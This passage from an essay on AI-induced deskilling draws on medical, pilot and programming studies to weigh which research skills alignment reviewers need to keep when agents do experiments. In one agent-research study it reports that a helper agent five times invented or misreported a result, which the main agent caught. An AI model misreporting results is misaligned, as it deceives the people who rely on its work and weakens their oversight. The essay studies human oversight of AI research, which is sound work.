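Seniority looks like a poor guide to who has kept a skill. The two larger studies found that recent practice mattered more than career experience, but they tested precise control of an aircraft. Extending the finding to scientific judgement is a guess, though a reasonable one given how many errors the 747 pilots made with 18,000 flying hours. Aviation rules also required these pilots to have regular training and checks. Alignment researchers have no such system, so they could plausibly lose more skill.

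The finding about attention suggests an easy precaution for reviewers who can't do much research themselves. When the flight computer works out where to begin a descent, airlines expect the crew to make their own rough calculation. Reviewers could likewise write down what they expect an experiment to show before they open the agent's results. This might help experienced people keep what they know, but Kessel and Wickens' experiment suggests it is less likely to teach beginners.

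The comparison with aviation is weakest for alignment research that has no clear test. Six pilots flew the wrong heading after breaking off their landing, and the researchers could count these errors because the chart gave the correct heading. If reviewers became equally unreliable at judging whether an experiment bears on real danger, their employer would often have no agreed answer to check their judgments against.

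## What medicine shows about doctors who work with AI

None of the modern pilot studies tested the same pilots before and after they came to rely on automation, so estimates of how much skill they had lost were partly guesses. Medicine offers a closer comparison because clinics have records of what doctors found before they started using AI. The best-known case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors' work by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the camera image and mark suspected growths on the screen.

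### The Polish colonoscopy study

Four Polish clinics introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, their doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations, 795 before the introduction and 648 after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

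| Examinations without AI | Before | After | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | about 0 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of not finding one.

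This comparison is observational, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out. The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial that decided by date whether the AI was on, but nobody randomised patients to come before or after the system arrived. Anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result.

### What the critics object to

Quite a lot did change between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Among those examined without AI, the later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, calls such differences a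 major concern because statistical adjustment probably did not remove all of their effect. Their net effect is not obvious, since men have more adenomas, which should have raised the later rate, while younger people have fewer.

The results with AI switched on strengthen the concern that the patients differed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. A previous randomised trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, so one would expect doctors using it to beat the 28.4% they had earlier achieved without it. Their rate was slightly lower, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

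Zhou also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they pulled the camera back. The omission matters more because the clinics had become much busier, and doctors who hurried would have found less even if the AI had never affected them.

The study included only 19 doctors, and their detection rates fell unevenly. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. On these figures, the women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, although they did only about a quarter of the examinations. The rate fell by 12 points at the clinic where it started highest and by less than four points at the two where it started lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results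 to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Another objection is that the measures in the last two rows of the table, adenomas per examination and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, much like the detection rate, but it varies so much between patients that a study of this size could easily miss a real change. Advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes a drop of nearly half. The results are also compatible with doctors having missed mostly small growths, which would be a real but less dangerous loss.

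The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but warn against treating it as a reason to give up AI. In another, Levartovsky and Kopylov bring up the detection of serrated lesions, a type of growth that the study did not count. Budzyń and colleagues replied that the effect might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. Their reply did not address Zhou's commentary, but the original paper had already listed the missing withdrawal times and the suspended screening programme among its limitations.

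### Later studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is quicker to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory test. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. For the seven less experienced doctors, they were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

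For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, if the two measures are comparable. However, these doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. The less experienced doctors did find more with AI, but they were still learning. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, which is long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

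Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were working without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegians were tested after it was no longer available. The effect may therefore be temporary. Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival research groups.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a single Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, which is closer to the Polish arrangement. It compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations kept up a high rate without AI, and the weaker doctors showed no significant change. However, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the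 results but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. It also mistakenly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) interprets the Japanese data less favourably. Without AI, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Patients were not randomised, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching did not account for. If the letter is right, a detection rate can stay steady or rise while doctors get worse at finding dangerous growths. Similarly, a research reviewer using AI could catch more small coding errors but miss a flaw in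 the experiment's design.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups were themselves weakened by using it at other times. A large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026), avoids that problem by comparing randomly chosen veterans' hospitals that received AI devices with others that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with devices and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without. The gain was measured with AI available, so it doesn't show how those doctors would do if the devices were taken away.

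### Being misled by AI and losing a skill

Experiments on automation bias test how seeing an AI's answer affects doctors' judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did worse on the images with wrong suggestions. The least experienced were misled most, but even very experienced radiologists were often misled.

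That experiment cannot show lasting skill loss, because a radiologist who accepted a wrong suggestion might have read the same image correctly without it. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise distinguish automation bias, a momentary failure of judgement, from a slower process in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it. They think the slower change is harmless if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend separately measuring performance with and without AI.

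The Polish result is hard to place in either category. The AI was off during those examinations, so it could not have misled anyone, but the doctors were still using it on other days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy images when AI marked polyps, and a mammography study in which detection fell when readers expected AI support.

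If the doctors had only got into the habit of looking less carefully, they might recover quickly once they knew they would not have AI help, which would fit the Norwegian result. If they had become worse at recognising adenomas, they would need practice. An AI lab would have to know which problem its reviewers had, because hiding the AI's verdict until they have written their own could reduce automation bias but would not restore lost knowledge.

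### A year in radiation oncology

Planning a cancer patient's radiation treatment involves more judgement than spotting polyps, because several plans may be acceptable. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year-long study of a North American hospital group that had introduced an AI system to draft these plans for staff to review and adjust. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and recorded 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

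The system was a success by the hospital's own measures. Planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But the researchers saw one dosimetrist, who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, stop at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior doctor said his intuition was "rusting". By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

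The only direct test of skill loss was a workshop exercise in which the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. Ehsan and colleagues call the exercise informal and give no times for it. Most of the evidence for skill loss is therefore self-reported, and people could have overestimated or underestimated their own loss. The change in the dosimetrist's working habits is better supported, because the researchers watched it happen. That change caused no errors and left the plans within acceptable limits, so it didn't show up in the hospital's figures.

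Experience seemed to matter too. Senior staff knew to distrust the system on unusual cases, while newer colleagues sometimes trusted it even then. A few people had invented their own ways to keep up their skills, though nobody measured whether these helped. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another got his team to bet a coffee on what the system would propose before they ran it.

### How much this says about research reviewers

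The medical evidence makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that experienced people can get worse at a perceptual task within a few months of starting to use AI. The decline appeared in one observational study with serious confounding, and the Norwegian and Japanese studies did not find it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, also calls the evidence inconsistent. The radiation study suggests that something similar might happen with more complex judgement, but it barely tested this.

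The colonoscopy evidence may also understate the risk to researchers. The doctors still handled the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, while the AI only highlighted suspicious spots. An alignment researcher may hand the entire experiment to an agent and see only the results. However, researchers have more time to catch what they miss at first.

An AI lab would find it hard to measure such a loss in its own staff. In medicine, laboratories can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma, and radiologists have minimum reading volumes and test sets with known answers. Even with a clear measure, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would require about 820 examinations before and 820 after, by a standard sample-size calculation. Ten research reviewers who each checked one project a week would need more than a year and a half to complete each set of 820, and someone would have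 to know which projects were flawed.

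## What trials of AI assistance show about later unaided work

The Polish colonoscopy study could not separate the effect of AI from other changes at the clinics that winter. Randomised trials largely avoid this problem because they assign the AI at random. In the trials most relevant to research, people work with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone takes a test without it. The tasks include programming, mathematics and legal drafting, which have more in common with research than looking for polyps does. But most trials are short, and most participants are learning something new.

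### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them could use a chat assistant capable of writing correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, working out what a piece of code does and explaining the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these abilities partly because people need them to supervise code written by AI.

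According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin reported a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which they call 17%, although it is about 15%. On either figure, the AI group scored roughly a quarter lower. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people). With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

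The programmers with AI were not significantly faster on average, though all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not. The gap in quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them on their own. That is plausible, but they had not planned this comparison in advance.

At every level of general coding experience, participants without AI scored higher on average. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding.

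Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
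| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%, slightly above the average for people who had no AI. This difference doesn't establish that asking for explanations prevents the loss, because it comes from comparing the more successful half of one group with the whole of the other. The more successful half of the people without AI would also have beaten their group's average. The groups are also tiny, and the two people with the highest scores may simply have been good programmers.

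The assistant in this trial only answered questions, and some participants spent several minutes working out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less of that effort from users. They did not test this prediction, but it matters for alignment research, where agents already do whole projects.

The pilot studies also show how hard it can be to enforce unassisted practice. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. Employees may be more cooperative than paid online participants, but they are also busier.

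### Giving up sooner

People who have just used AI may also try less hard without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 American adults online to solve 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some of them had an assistant that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then lost the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

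Part of this gap probably arose because the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI, because people who were bad at fractions could reach the threshold with the assistant's help.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone on easy problems first. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a gap of six points instead of 17. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was small enough to be due to chance. They report that the overall pattern also appeared in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

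In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had not used the AI solved 89%. The three groups had scored about the same on the first test, but it had only three easy problems, so those scores were weak evidence of who would cope with harder problems or who tended to make an effort.

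The control group had just had more practice, and the AI group may have become less willing to work at a problem. This was not deskilling in the ordinary sense, because people do not forget fractions in 15 minutes. Pay did not depend on correct answers, which made it easy to give up. A research reviewer has better reasons to persist than someone earning $3.40 for a short online study. But even a skilled reviewer who stops after ten minutes will miss a flaw that takes an hour of hard thought to find.

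### Trials in which people improved

Other trials found that people worked better on their own after using AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, summarises one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Those who had access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, and they kept most of the gain a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains when they worked alone.

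According to Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 law students in a University of Minnesota trial carried out four tasks in sequence, some using AI from the start and others only for final editing. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away. Since both groups used AI at some point, the trial mainly shows that the timing of AI use matters. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

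The most encouraging result for experienced professionals comes from patent lawyers. The Signal, a newsletter about AI, reports that Autor and colleagues randomised access to AI among 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. In a final test without AI, the lawyers who had been using it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others. Among senior lawyers, the difference was 0.45. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn and took the place of learning for others.

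This is good evidence that experts do not inevitably lose skill when they work with AI, but the AI may not explain the whole result. Under the plan registered as the trial began, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the AI group also received training in how to use the tool for patent drafting, which may have improved their drafting directly. Google was also closely involved. It employed one of the investigators, and the AI group was made larger in the plan partly to help Google gain users for its product.

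Under the plan, lawyers were also to criticise and mark up two sample drafts, which is close to what a research reviewer does. Neither Yao nor The Signal reports separate results for this task, so the published averages may reflect skill at writing patents more than skill at finding faults in them. Like the colonoscopy doctors, the lawyers were still doing the work themselves, with help.

### Who did the thinking

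In the trials with programmers, on fractions, and by Contractor and Reyes, people who used AI to understand the task did better afterwards than people who had it do the task for them. This fits Bainbridge's explanation that people learn from the work they do themselves. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more able or more interested to begin with.

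To rule this out, researchers have to assign the kind of help as well as access to it. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) that did this with about 1,000 secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and not detectably worse on the exam.

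This is the best evidence that the design of the help matters. But as Fan points out, the researchers randomised what the chatbot offered and could not randomise how much the students thought. A student can click through hints with little thought, or study a complete solution carefully.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change people's behaviour by deducting points for help. In their trial, 124 adults arranged objects according to logical rules. Some had no AI, and others could have it reveal the position of one object, for either a small or a larger deduction. The group with no AI improved most and the group with the small deduction improved least, but the evidence for a difference between groups was weak. Improvement was more closely related to the share of time a person spent on a puzzle before asking for help. Once Wu and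 colleagues took that into account, the number of requests made no difference. Again, the participants decided how long to try before asking.

In the same trial, people's results with AI were better than their results without it. An employer who judges reviewers by the reports they produce with AI could therefore overestimate how well they would do on their own.

But making people do more of the thinking does not always help them learn. Fan discusses a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when the feedback gave them specific directions as when it only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often could not act on the prompts. In another trial, by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and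 guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The people did the task and the AI criticised their attempts, which reverses the usual roles in automated research.

### Using a skill and forming one

Fan distinguishes between people who use AI to apply a skill they already have and people who are still learning that skill. The same person can be in either group, depending on the subject. A programmer with ten years' experience is skilled in a familiar language but is a beginner with a new library.

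Most of the trials therefore test whether people acquire a skill, so they are better evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling. The main exception is the trial of patent lawyers, where the result was positive for senior lawyers and mixed for juniors. That would make sense if people need some expertise before they can learn from AI's work. But this is one trial, and the difference could have other explanations, such as the kind of drafting each group did during the three months.

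Alignment researchers are likely to be experienced practitioners and learners at the same time, since agents may keep inventing methods that are new even to experienced reviewers. Judging by the trial with programmers, a researcher who has an agent do all the work on a new method could keep their old skills but fail to learn the method well enough to check it.

Fan's larger complaint is that nobody measures AI's effect on skill at the scale at which people now use it. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers, but the records do not show what those people can do without AI. Trials do test this, but with about 1,000 people at most. Fan argues that current measurements could not detect an erosion of skills across the population, but does not claim that one is happening.

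The trials are also short compared with a research career. In one of the longer trials Fan reviews, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had not. None of the trials covered here followed expert researchers over several years.

Some studies cover years, but without random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from an online mathematics platform to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they can't. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval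 2% to 44%). On unsupervised tests they rose by 85%, so those results alone would have suggested that students were improving. Because the study compares successive groups of students, it suggests that later students learned less, not that anyone forgot what they knew.

Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. The records did not show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among most programmers, stronger signs of AI use went with slightly slower improvement. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs went with a rating gain that was smaller by about 6% of the average gain. Programmers on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI showed no significant slowdown. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, people whose practice had shifted further towards these signs of AI use did somewhat better,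 although this result was borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, had filtered out people who let it replace their practice.

If that explanation is right, a test without AI can identify who has kept learning. But the measure may partly reflect skill, since people solve more problems on the first attempt as they become better programmers. The elite competitors were also unusually able and motivated from the start.

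### What Anthropic's staff think

Some self-reported evidence comes from AI researchers themselves. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to it.

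The central worry is that using Claude may weaken the coding skills people need to supervise it, which Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". One employee was more concerned about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to do the work alone. Another explained that people who track down an error by hand also read code and documents that turn out to be irrelevant, and gradually learn how the whole system works. They lose that when Claude goes straight to the source of the error. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way" that an inexperienced person would not have recognised as a problem.

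Some engineers deliberately work without Claude now and then, even on problems they know it could solve. One said, "It helps me keep myself sharp," but Anthropic did not test whether it does.

Others thought the worry was misplaced. One said they had learned faster because AI let them try out ideas more quickly. Another admitted to losing skills as a software engineer but expected to recover them if necessary. A third said that people who fear getting rusty assume coding will go back to how it was before AI, which this engineer did not expect.

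People need the skill to check Claude's work now, whether or not they ever write code by hand again. The third engineer's argument therefore doesn't resolve the concern about supervision, though he or she may well be right about the future of coding. The second engineer could also be right, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial does not rule out a quick recovery. But a reviewer who no longer notices certain flaws gets little warning that anything is wrong, so it is hard to know when to start recovering.

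The survey has serious limits as evidence of skill loss. Nobody took a test, and the interviews give no count of how many people held each view. Responses were not anonymous, so employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their company's product. Anthropic recruited participants through open messages on internal channels and by contacting 207 people directly, of whom 31% replied. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer.

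The survey also describes an earlier stage of automation, since a year later Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own rating. One senior engineer in the 2025 interviews was not very worried, because they mostly used Claude when the right answer was already clear, and had learned to recognise right answers by writing software without AI. The engineer thought someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

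## Choosing which research skills to keep

An alignment lab can't have its reviewers practise every research skill by hand, because that would use up the time its agents save, so it has to decide which skills reviewers need to check the agents' work. The Anthropic engineer who learned to recognise right answers by writing software without AI may have needed all of that practice or only part of it.

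### The skills in one project

A project like Chen and colleagues' sycophancy study takes at least seven skills, from framing the question to judging what the result means for safety. One is spotting confounds, or other possible explanations for a result. If every user in a sycophancy test is wrong, for example, a model that always disagrees gets a perfect score.

Reviewers draw on all these skills, though they use them differently from the people who do the work.

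| Skill | What a reviewer uses it for | Can people learn it without doing the research? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Telling whether the experiment addresses the original worry | Partly, by talking with people who do research |
| Designing the comparison | Noticing a missing control or an unfairly weak rival method | Partly, by criticising other people's designs |
| Writing and debugging code | Tracing a reported number back to what the program did | People can learn to read code, but probably not to find subtle faults |
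| Reading raw model outputs | Seeing what a score leaves out | Yes, if they read outputs from other people's experiments |
| Analysing data | Telling a real effect from chance | Mostly, through courses and old data |
| Spotting confounds | Thinking of another explanation for the result | Familiar ones, yes; new ones probably take experience |
| Judging what a result means for safety | Deciding how much confidence the result deserves | Unclear |

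Nobody appears to have tested these skills separately in alignment researchers, so the last column is a judgement from related evidence. The entry on debugging has the most support, because programmers who learned a new library with AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors. The last skill is the hardest to place, because even doing more research may not teach it well. Researchers rarely find out whether their judgement about a real danger was right.

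### Two papers written by agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

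One question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality as a position in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights. David Africa of the AI Security Institute gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject". The other question was how to warn users, without being given the right answers, that a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave that paper 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject".

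The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. People had to patch one bug in the software that ran the agents and also asked for clearer writing.

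Both reviewers still found the papers hard to read, but their main objections were about the research.

| Paper | Objection | Skill behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The agent chose five traits without a principled reason, and the results didn't extend to ten | Designing the comparison |
| Personality | It lacked a control model trained on general instructions | Designing the comparison |
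| Personality | It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Spotting confounds |
| Personality | Its training texts were few and poorly justified, which may be why the harmful behaviour it wanted to study never appeared | Experience of training models |
| Personality | Its method was no better than the existing one when both had equal capacity, so its purpose was unclear | Framing the question |
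| Data alarm | A few warning signals failed, and the agent concluded that no signal from inside the model could work | Judging what a result means |
| Data alarm | The alarm it recommended was very close to published methods | Framing the question |
| Data alarm | The main text and the appendix described different alarms | Tracing a result back to the code |
| Data alarm | It wrote its own version of a rival method although the original code was public | Designing the comparison |
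| Data alarm | It tested mainly on artificial changes to the data and used too few datasets with real ones | Designing the comparison |

Some of these objections could go under a different skill, but the pattern is fairly clear. Four of the ten are about the comparison, and only one couldn't be settled without the code. The last objection shows why the choice of data matters. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

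But Africa and Nguyen reviewed finished papers, which gave them little chance to find errors in the code. Kirgis and colleagues separately read the code and the agents' logs, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

Analysing the logs took more than a hundred hours, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two members of the team. The logs contained details missing from the papers. For example, the agent working on personality had planned to spend about two days exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. Someone who read only the paper could have found the choice of method odd without knowing that the agent had never properly tried the others.

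An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the traits were hand-picked and that the failure of six signals did not prove that none could work. However, it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. It never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer can recognise a good paper or rejects everything. If AI reviewers turn out to be reliable at finding flaws, people would contribute most by deciding which flaws matter.

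Even there, the human expert was not clearly better. Africa thought it significant, with reservations, that a model could adopt a style associated with misbehaviour without misbehaving. The AI reviewer, apparently discussing the same experiment, raised what seems a fair objection, that training a model on a harmless tone and then finding no harmful actions is "close to definitional".

The reviews suggest that hands-on experience helped. Nguyen wrote that he knew from his own work that the failed signals don't work. Africa knew that the harmful behaviours are hard to produce, so when they didn't appear he suspected the training data. A reviewer who had never tried to produce them might not have questioned their absence. But all the reviewers had such experience, so the study can't show that the experience was necessary.

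Experience may also have biased the reviewers. Both knew that an AI had written the paper, and both had already answered the question in their own way. Africa complained in an aside that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, but the agent had never seen that paper.

Two papers is also a very small sample. Another run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but the original authors didn't grade it. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stronger models already exist, so the agents' weaknesses may have changed.

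### The case for letting old skills go

Programmers have given up a basic skill before without obvious harm. Early programmers often wrote assembly language, in which each line corresponds to roughly one instruction for the processor. Programmers now usually write more readable code, which compilers translate into those instructions. Most never check the compiler's output, and many couldn't. By analogy, research reviewers could forget how to write training code and concentrate on judging results.

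The analogy works for some research skills. When a rented machine crashes, the failure is obvious, and an agent can keep trying fixes until the machine works. Reviewers probably don't need to be good at fixing these crashes. A poorly chosen dataset is harder to notice because the experiment still runs and produces a normal-looking result.

Compilers are also reliable in a way that AI researchers are not. A compiler translates decisions that a programmer has already made, and the definition of the programming language determines whether the translation is correct. Many people use the same compiler, so they tend to find its errors. An agent makes many of the research decisions itself, may make them differently next time, and has no comparable definition of a good experiment to follow. Agents' decisions were the main problem in both papers. Some people still read assembly, for instance to build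 compilers or look for security flaws, so even this skill has become rare without disappearing.

In March 2026, before the reviews, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) made a different argument for dropping hands-on work. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. He did not expect it to substantially automate judgement within 18 months, including turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which research directions matter. He therefore wanted funders to stop paying people to implement other people's ideas and to invest in researchers with good taste.

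This is a good reason to keep framing and judgement high on the list, but the forecast is uncertain. Africa calls the numerical evidence on turning concerns into questions "thin". His evidence on strategic judgement is mostly that AI companies have not claimed to have automated it. The study by Kirgis and colleagues fits his view but does not independently support it, because he was one of the two reviewers.

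Some evidence also suggests that judgement won't stay scarce. According to gentic.news's summary of a report by Anthropic, the best model's choice of the next research step beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than recognising that a whole project should stop. The agents in the two case studies made many small corrections, but neither started again with a new approach, even though both had more than half of their model budget left.

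Anthropic also found that its staff usually did high-level design themselves, but kept revising which tasks they gave to AI. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of their use of the company's coding agent in six months.

Africa also doesn't explain how future researchers would acquire good taste if they no longer ran experiments and saw them fail.

### Learning to judge a field by talking to its practitioners

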